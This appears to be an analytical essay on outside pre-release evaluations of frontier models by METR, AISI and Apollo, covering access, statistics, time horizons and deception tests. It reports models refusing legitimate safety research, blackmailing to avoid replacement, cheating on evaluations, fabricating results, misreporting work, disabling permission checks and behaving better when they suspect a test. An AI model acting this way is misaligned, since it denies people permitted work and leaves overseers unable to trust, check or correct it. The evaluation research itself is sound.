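| AL1 | Queries only, but with checkpoints, safeguard-free versions, raw chain of thought and switchable filters | Outline of training topics, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
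| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

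They match these levels to three standards in the EU Code: "best practice," "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and the Code leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined. They also worked from public information, so some testers may have received more access than was publicly reported.

AL1 is meant as a minimum, but few documented tests reach it. METR's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol came close to AL1, though the length of that test is unknown. For Mythos 5.1, METR had more information than AL1 requires in some respects, but half the required time. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today.

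A developer that can't give testers more time could partly make up for it with good documentation, which saves them from working things out for themselves, and log-probabilities, which reduce the number of samples they need. But this help has limits. A tester with one week may not have time to read the documentation, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden backdoor (a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off) can be very hard to find from outside, even with the whole training dataset.

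### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p each time it faces a certain situation, and that a tester puts it in that situation n times. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300, about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs.

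METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times in each of three scenarios, involving blackmail, leaking and a death, and saw no misbehavior. Pooling the 30 runs puts the upper limit on the rate of misbehavior at about 10%, but this assumes that the model is equally likely to misbehave in all three scenarios, which there is no strong reason to believe. For any one scenario, ten clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as 26%.

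The bound weakens further if the tester might overlook misbehaviour. METR also used a monitor to look for deliberate underperformance in 51 transcripts, and staff dismissed all seven of its alerts as false alarms. In an earlier METR trial, the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. If it caught every case, 51 clean transcripts would put the upper bound at about 6%. With a 79% catch rate, the bound rises to a little over 7%, or more if real underperformance is harder to spot than the artificial kind.

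Developers sometimes look for much rarer events. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. A tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs, and with 300 runs the chance would be 3%. The comparison with Anthropic's figure is rough, because one run by an agent can contain many outputs. Still, outsiders studying rare behaviour might learn more from the company's monitoring records than from their own tests.

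Testers can run many copies of a short test at the same time, so the number of runs may depend more on computing power than on how many days they have. Long tasks need more computing power. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) for each attempt. Staff may also have to check the results by hand. In the same evaluation, a monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14.

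### Errors that more runs do not cure

Repeating a test makes its result more precise but doesn't correct a bad method. The usual problem in capability tests is poor elicitation, meaning that testers don't draw out everything the model can do. METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR said it had tested o3 and o4-mini with only simple scaffolds and expected higher scores with more effort.

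The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's test results. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's usual scaffold, but under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The comparison is approximate because the sets of tasks weren't identical. Still, a tester who had tried only the Codex scaffold could have run it thousands of times and still underestimated the model. METR suspects that OpenAI designed that scaffold for a different style of work.

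The other error is to test a different model from the one customers get. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5. After their joint test of o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that findings might differ for an updated version.

When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic therefore considered scores from all the snapshots in its final assessment. An outside tester with only one snapshot can't do this, and may get one that is weak in the area it is testing.

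The gap between testing and release can also be long. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later. METR's later assessment of Anthropic calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early." The changes after that date may have been trivial, but only Anthropic can know. A long testing window can make this problem worse, because the model may change while outsiders are still testing it. Charnock and colleagues concede that this could happen during the 20 business days they recommend.

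### Whether a week is enough

METR's testing periods have roughly doubled since 2024, from six days with o1-preview to ten business days in September 2026. They were even longer in the spring and summer of 2025, when METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and, by its own estimate, three weeks on o3 and o4-mini, the longest periods in the table. AISI's published testing periods for Anthropic's models did not get longer between September 2025 and February 2026. Some testing periods were already long in early 2024, when OpenAI's outside red-teamers began work on versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before launch, although it isn't known how long any one of them had access.

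The kinds of access outside testers get have probably improved more than the time they get. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that greater access and better evaluation methods had made the GPT-5 test more meaningful than those of earlier models. By June 2026, METR had access to a final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning and the developer's answers for a single model.

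A developer might argue that testers don't need a month, since they can run tests they have already built on a new model in a few days. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports this. METR published it a week after OpenAI warned it about the possible bug, and all the results in it date from after the warning, except those labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. A week with prepared tests was enough to give a useful answer to METR's question, which was whether the model fitted the existing trend.

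Prepared tests are less useful when a model is too capable for them to measure its limits. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) could not establish one from these tests and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It relied partly on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model was roughly on trend.

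Investigating a strange result also takes time. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and so tend to find only the obvious problems. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

A week is enough to compare a model with its predecessors, but it may be far too short to find out what is new about it. Developers could help by giving testers an early checkpoint for building and debugging their experiments, then the final version for a week of reruns. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the early checkpoint came only three days before its replacement.

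## Outside measurements of dangerous capabilities

METR designed its best-known measure, the time horizon, to compare each new model with earlier ones, so it suits a short test. But developers already run far more benchmarks than METR can, and a time horizon helps them only if it provides information that those benchmarks don't. In November 2025 METR could still estimate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon to within a usable range. Such estimates became much harder in 2026, because METR ran short of difficult tasks and one model cheated so often that its score depended on how METR counted the cheating.

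### How METR estimates a time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gets the number:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
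2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of these tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
3. Staff try out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and choose one. The model then makes six attempts at each task in the main set, or about 1,000 runs in all.
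4. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them.
5. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

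Success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length, which the curve does not show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

A long horizon also means less than it seems to. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee would probably finish sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messy tasks.

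The estimate is most reliable when the suite has many tasks near the point where the model starts to fail. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Models at the end of the scale

Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026. METR ran an early version on its usual suite and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Anthropic's system card that April had reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and METR's result corroborates this. In November, METR had measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Even doubling every four months would have raised that to only about six hours by April. The comparison is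 rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. But METR's result is still some evidence for the leap Anthropic reported, because METR keeps many of its tasks private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them.

Anthropic already knew the model was unusually capable, so a firm upper limit would have been more useful, but METR couldn't provide one. METR's interval runs from about one working day to well over a working week.

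Anthropic also had to decide whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. As evidence of such acceleration, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition. Even a precise time horizon would not have settled the question, because much of senior researchers' work is long, loosely defined and hard to score.

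METR couldn't establish an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its 38 hard tasks in June either. The model generally beat the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

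Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model every day and didn't think it was close to replacing them. Anthropic also searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes. In 41 the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case the model tried to pass off its code as a human's so that the code would need only one reviewer instead of two.

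Anthropic accurately described METR's testing as "consistent with this conclusion," but the tasks alone were weak corroboration. They couldn't find the model's upper limit, so they couldn't show that it was below a threshold. METR's observations about the model's judgment are better evidence, because METR and Anthropic watched it do different work and both saw it overlook instructions and make poor decisions. Still, Anthropic had far more examples, so it probably learned little about these weaknesses from METR.

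### When the model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the same month went wrong in a different way. METR used its standard suite, but the model cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

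GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also cheated, but rarely enough that METR could still estimate its time horizon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Rearranging the formula above gives

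h = t × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/k)

With k = 1, the same model behaviour gives three different horizons, depending on how the tester treats cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is about 7 hours. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the model succeeded in 30 of the remaining 60 attempts and the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is about 37 hours.

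METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed even more:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval's upper end is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to get a passing score, which is real and possibly dangerous, but not its ability to do the research. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate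 all three estimates.

METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach Critical, the highest level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Cheating might have affected the benchmark scores too, since a model that cheats on METR's tasks may cheat on others. But cheating usually raises scores, so an unremarkable score is still mildly reassuring even if the model cheated somewhat.

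OpenAI also knew about the cheating. Its system card, quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." METR corroborated this and reported that it had detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. OpenAI would have found that comparison hard to make from its own tests. METR cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats.

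METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, arguing that if OpenAI can detect and report fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is more cautious about this reading, and points out that Apollo found the model much less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it knew it was being tested. METR's inference does seem weak, because catching clumsy cheating is little evidence that anyone would catch careful cheating. METR partly acknowledges this problem, saying it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

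Cheating also occurs outside METR's tasks and in models other than OpenAI's. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who reads only the final scores can therefore mistake skill at finding loopholes for skill at hacking or research. Checking the transcripts is slow, and outsiders who do it carefully may give a developer good reason to recheck its own scores.

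### Relying on the developer's evidence

By September, METR was relying heavily on information from the developer, such as the 212 benchmark scores Anthropic supplied for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR also used a source it could not disclose for that model, and this source made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

METR added three tests of its own. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on the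 other two tests, which require more judgment.

METR concluded that the speedrun result was consistent with "an above-trend increase in specific capabilities relevant for AI R&D." It suspected that these capabilities alone were not enough for full automation or drastic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its executive summary that the model's ability to accelerate research was in line with current trends and that METR's findings were consistent with this. Both statements can be true, because a model can improve unusually fast at one kind of research task without speeding up a whole company. But the summary left out METR's qualification, which appears only in METR's text about 35 pages later.

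If Anthropic and METR both start from Anthropic's benchmark scores, an error in the scores will mislead them both, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two. METR could hardly verify the scores with its three tests, but it could judge whether Anthropic had interpreted them sensibly. That judgment is useful, but it is more like a review than an independent measurement.

METR's tests and its interview with an Anthropic researcher corroborated each other most strongly on the weakness in judgment that METR saw in Sunlight and LMCA. The researcher had noticed the same weakness, so the tests gave some independent support to an impression that an outsider would otherwise have had to take on trust.

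Later that month METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model was level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly ahead of it in AI research but far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic again described the external findings as consistent with its determination. But METR had said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings may therefore support Anthropic's general picture of the model, but they don't confirm that Anthropic applied its threshold correctly.

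Testing a model is also a poor way to answer METR's second question, because evidence that AI has already accelerated a company's research is mostly in the company's own records. METR used much more internal information when it returned to the subject in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR used the same mix of sources to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this judgment mainly on the speedrun, Anthropic's questionnaire answers and another interview with a researcher.

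### The shortage of hard tasks

METR could rely less on developers if it had harder tasks, but making them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on a 16-hour task takes 48 hours. A 100-hour task takes 300 hours, plus the time of anyone who tries and fails, and a suite needs many such tasks. The benefit may not last long, since extending a suite from 16-hour to 64-hour tasks would cover only two more doublings of the time horizon.

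Long tasks also cost more to run. AISI has found that raising an agent's limit on computing power changes its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate a model even with suitable tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's update on public models, warned that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

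Developers' internal teams have the same problem. Anthropic's recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated AI research tasks. Anthropic still ran these tasks on Mythos 5 to compare it with earlier models, but no longer relied on them for its conclusion. It didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also said it was less confident about automated research in its August 2026 risk report than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests were no longer informative.

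But an internal team has more sources of evidence. Anthropic can ask hundreds of staff how useful a model is, and it can build tests from its own records. In one of these tests, CoBench, a model is given a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. An outsider could not build such a test without the company's records.

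Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although it seemed to Anthropic somewhat more useful for this kind of work. It may have scored lower because it tended to stop investigating sooner. Having outsiders examine a test like this might help Anthropic more than another score on a public benchmark, but they would need much deeper access than METR had for its release evaluations.

METR is also trying other methods. One is to use tasks with no pass mark, such as the speedrun, on which better models can keep scoring higher. Another is to measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to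 match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This comes closer to what the threshold is about, which is whether AI accelerates research. But it needs human participants, so it would be hard to fit into a ten-day test of a secret model. One script is also a narrow sample of AI research, and current models do best on clear, measurable targets like a script's running time.

### SecureBio and biology

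In biology, SecureBio spent about eight days testing GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. SecureBio can quickly compare a new model with older ones by using prepared sets of questions, but it must first correct for the questions that the older models refused.

Readers need a lot of detail to judge such a correction, including the refusal rate for each set of questions. OpenAI's system cards give less detail than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" by comparison, although he thought the model was unlikely to pose major new risks.

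Even flawless test questions would leave much unmeasured. Anthropic considers its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging its most capable models. Some of its strongest evidence about Mythos 5 came from a two-day exercise in which people used the model on a plant pathology problem. Teams of biologists without specialist knowledge of the field outperformed teams of plant pathologists overall. Expert graders estimated that a two-person team's output represented 40 to 95 working days. Such a test shows what people can accomplish with a model, including where their own expertise stops mattering, but the recruitment and planning it requires are hard to fit into an eight-day window.

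Outside biologists can also contribute without testing the new model themselves. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, contributed to one of the automated biology tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5. Once outsiders have written a good test, the developer can run it on every later model with its own staff and computing power. The developer still controls how it runs the test and what it reports.

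### Comparing models from different companies

Developers can test their competitors' public models, and Anthropic sometimes does. More often, it takes competitors' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. Those scores may come from tests that used different scaffolds and amounts of computing power, and each company has an interest in looking good.

METR has estimated time horizons for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers, using the same tasks and scoring rules. This lets it tell a developer whether a new model is ahead of other developers' models or only ahead of the developer's own previous model. AISI makes similar comparisons of hacking ability, including how far openly downloadable models lag behind the leading closed ones.

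No developer could compare its unreleased models with its competitors', because the competitors would not share them. For its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is probably the clearest case of capability testing that companies could not have done alone, however many staff or computers they had.

METR may choose a different scaffold for each model, which is fair if it gets the best performance from each but makes the test conditions less uniform. METR also doesn't test every model. When it added Mythos Preview to its public list in May 2026, it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, so the time horizon now works best for ranking models that are no longer the most capable.

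## Outside tests of deception and sabotage

To find out whether a model deceives people, a tester has to invent a convincing situation in which the model would benefit from deception, then judge whether it lied, made a mistake or was playing along with the scenario. Apollo Research and AISI have both run such tests on unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has published their findings alongside its own in its system cards, so readers can sometimes see what the outside testers added.

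### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test whether an early checkpoint could commit sabotage and whether it tended to. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" and put it in situations where deceiving people would help. None of the tests used the ordinary kind of instruction to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Some details were crude, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co."

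In a summary that Anthropic reproduced, Apollo reported that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It took more initiative than earlier models in working against its developers, and sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also underperform on purpose when it read that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. Apollo did not think the checkpoint's attempts at subversion would have worked in practice, and found it less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI models.

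Apollo concluded that the checkpoint was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the checkpoint schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally."

### What Anthropic knew and what it changed

Anthropic replied that it had already seen much the same behaviour itself, and the rest of the system card makes this believable. Anthropic describes early checkpoints that planned terrorist attacks or tried to buy nuclear material when their system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives the model) invited it. It calls this willingness to follow harmful instructions the most concerning issue in its testing. A model that defers too much to its instructions will take "at any cost" literally, and Anthropic thinks this willingness explains most, though not all, of what Apollo saw.

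While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and they put it back. Anthropic doubted that this was the only cause, and several other training changes were needed to reduce the behaviour. In one internal test, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products to people asking for advice. Early checkpoints complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

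Apollo's finding was probably not new to Anthropic, although the company published no dated record from before Apollo's test. Anthropic fixed the underlying fault, but it would almost certainly have done so anyway, since its own staff had found examples at least as bad. Apollo also did not stop a release, since its advice was about an early checkpoint and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company meant to sell that version.

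Apollo added a comparison with the other frontier models it had studied, whereas Anthropic compared Opus 4 mainly with earlier Claude models. Apollo also gave the public a blunt warning in its own words. Anthropic called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning," a stronger reaction than "largely mirrored" suggests.

### A repair that Apollo did not test

Apollo did not run its tests on the final model. Anthropic wrote that it had no such results but gave no reason. Similar scenarios in its own automated audit led Anthropic to believe that the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models."

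The objection is that Apollo had advised against deployment, and the only evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem came from Anthropic. Some worrying behaviour also remained. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learned from emails that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and its only options were blackmail or accepting replacement. The final model chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement would share its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic had designed this scenario to be extreme, and thought such behaviour was rare elsewhere. But the result makes it harder to assume that Apollo would have found nothing worrying in the final model.

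Anthropic could reply that the remaining risk did not justify a second audit. Apollo itself had said that the checkpoint could not cause a catastrophe, and few customers would give a model instructions like Apollo's. Anthropic had found the main fault, seen the behaviour decline in its own tests, and concluded that the remaining concerns did not pose a major new risk. A second audit would have taken time just before a launch, and Anthropic might have learned little from it.

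This is a fair defence of the decision to release, but not of the failure to rerun Apollo's tests. Apollo already had the tests, so repeating them would have been much less work than building them. The results would have shown how much of the deception came from the fault Anthropic had repaired, which Anthropic could not say precisely. They would also have given the public an independent comparison of the model before and after the repair.

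Much therefore depends on how good Anthropic's own audit was. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the company's pre-release methods on models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three of these models and did not flag either of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and the study came eight months after the release of Opus 4.

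### Sonnet 4.5 noticed the tests

Apollo's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, were almost the reverse. Anthropic gave Apollo and AISI late checkpoints, and both sent preliminary findings at short notice. According to the summaries Anthropic published, Apollo found strategic deception in 0% of cases, against up to 12% on some tasks for the comparison models. The model still schemed, but only rarely, when the instructions pushed it hard towards a goal that rewarded subversion. Apollo saw no sign of the escalation it had seen in the early Opus 4 checkpoint.

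But Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo found that it said so unambiguously in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some tests, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, so Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion accounted for part of the good result.

AISI had similar trouble. It got access on 22 September and tested how Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it learned that its developers would replace it. Claude Sonnet 4 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times as often as Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.1 did so 3.3 times as often. Sonnet 4.5 also remarked unprompted on being tested in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% and 1.6% for the older models.

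Anthropic called both sets of findings generally consistent with its own understanding. It had used an automated auditor to test Sonnet 4.5 in more than 600 scenarios, and the model's score for misaligned behaviour was less than half of Sonnet 4's. The company already knew about the outsiders' main finding, because Sonnet 4.5 had refused or voiced suspicion in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts and staff had noticed this behaviour emerging during training.

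AISI's agreement with Anthropic's findings is also weaker corroboration than it looks, because AISI built its tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's auditing tool and on one of Anthropic's published scenarios. Apollo's agreement is stronger corroboration because Apollo used its own tests.

Evaluation awareness can reduce the value of a clean result a great deal. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other runs are informative about how often it would misbehave when it suspects nothing, so after *n* clean runs the 95% upper bound rises from about 3/*n* to roughly

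3 / [n × (1 − a)]

If the model recognises 58 of 100 clean runs as tests, only 42 count, and the limit rises from about 3% to about 7%. This is the pessimistic case, since a model might notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would have. The bigger difficulty is that testers don't know *a*. They can count the runs in which a model writes down its suspicion, but not those in which it suspects a test and doesn't mention it.

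Anthropic saw the problem as an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic scenarios, but did not think it changed the overall verdict. Many of its less obvious scenarios had raised no suspicion, and the model had behaved much the same in training, in tests, and in pilots with staff and customers. Real use is good evidence because real work looks less like a test. Outside testers with access only to the model don't have this evidence, so evaluation awareness limits them more than it limits the developer.

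### AISI's search for sabotage

AISI responded by making its tests more realistic. It wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage AI safety research. If so, each generation of models could make the next one harder to control. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

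Each test simulates a coding session at an AI company. A second AI model plays the user and makes up the results of the commands that the tested model runs. AISI started from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, but found that it often produced implausible users and suspiciously convenient tools. AISI therefore studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, communicates with Anthropic's servers, and built an imitation of the agent.

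The scenarios vary in four ways:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or, for comparison, improving its mathematics
- the work involved, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model works alone or with a user

By changing one of these at a time, AISI could see what the model was reacting to.

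To check how realistic its simulator was, AISI summarised tasks from records of its own staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, then ran those tasks again in the simulator. It showed the models one real and one simulated session and asked which came from a test. Most did no better than guessing, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also judged AISI's simulated sessions less test-like than those from the original Petri in 74% of comparisons.

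The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work because the requests themselves were unusually sensitive. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary from November 2025, distinguishes between awareness of being tested that comes from the environment and awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation mostly removed the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable. It may also matter less, since a model that suspects a test whenever it gets a sensitive request might do the same when the request is real.

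AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few sessions, and in every one that staff reviewed, the model had made a defensible choice or misunderstood the task. The result covers only one kind of sabotage. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so it knows less about that model than about the other three.

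AISI had not set out to study refusals, but it found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently declined to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 seldom did. When models refused, they sometimes objected to the research itself, arguing for example that a model's wish to preserve itself could be legitimate. At other times they said that humans should approve the work or that a model shouldn't take part in its own training. Refusals depended mainly on the aim of the research, and removing the threat to the model itself made no overall difference.

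The same thing happened when AISI staff asked for help with real research. Sonnet 4.5 refused twice, once over a simple text-formatting job that involved descriptions of the test scenarios. It helped with the other request after a researcher wrote a page explaining why the work mattered. The early version of Opus 4.5 refused the same request even with the explanation.

### A new finding that led to a change

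Anthropic wrote that AISI had drawn its attention to the refusals, and it was working on them by the time it tested Claude Opus 4.6. No employee had reported that such refusals got in the way of their work with Claude Code, although staff occasionally had to reword a request. The company reproduced the problem with a set of reasonable safety research requests. The 4.5 models refused about 60% of these requests, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

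AISI then checked the result with its own tests. In three working days of testing an early checkpoint, it found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. AISI later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. With Opus 4, by contrast, the outside tester had tested the fault but had not checked whether the repair worked.

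Of the outside findings about Anthropic's models described here, this one seems the most likely to have been missed without outside testers. Anthropic credited AISI with it, acted on it, and published the results. Anthropic's staff might have noticed the problem eventually, but they had used the models every day without treating the refusals as a problem. AISI noticed partly because it was a different kind of user. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own system card, but Anthropic had little to gain by crediting AISI.

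The two organisations explain the refusals somewhat differently. Anthropic thinks the models reacted to wording that often appears in attempted misuse, such as a user justifying a request at length before making it. Its analysis of the model's internal activity supports this, because the model seemed to classify harmless research requests as harmful. AISI's experiments suggest that the subject of a request also matters. Even Opus 4.6 refused safety research more often than the same tasks with an ordinary research aim.

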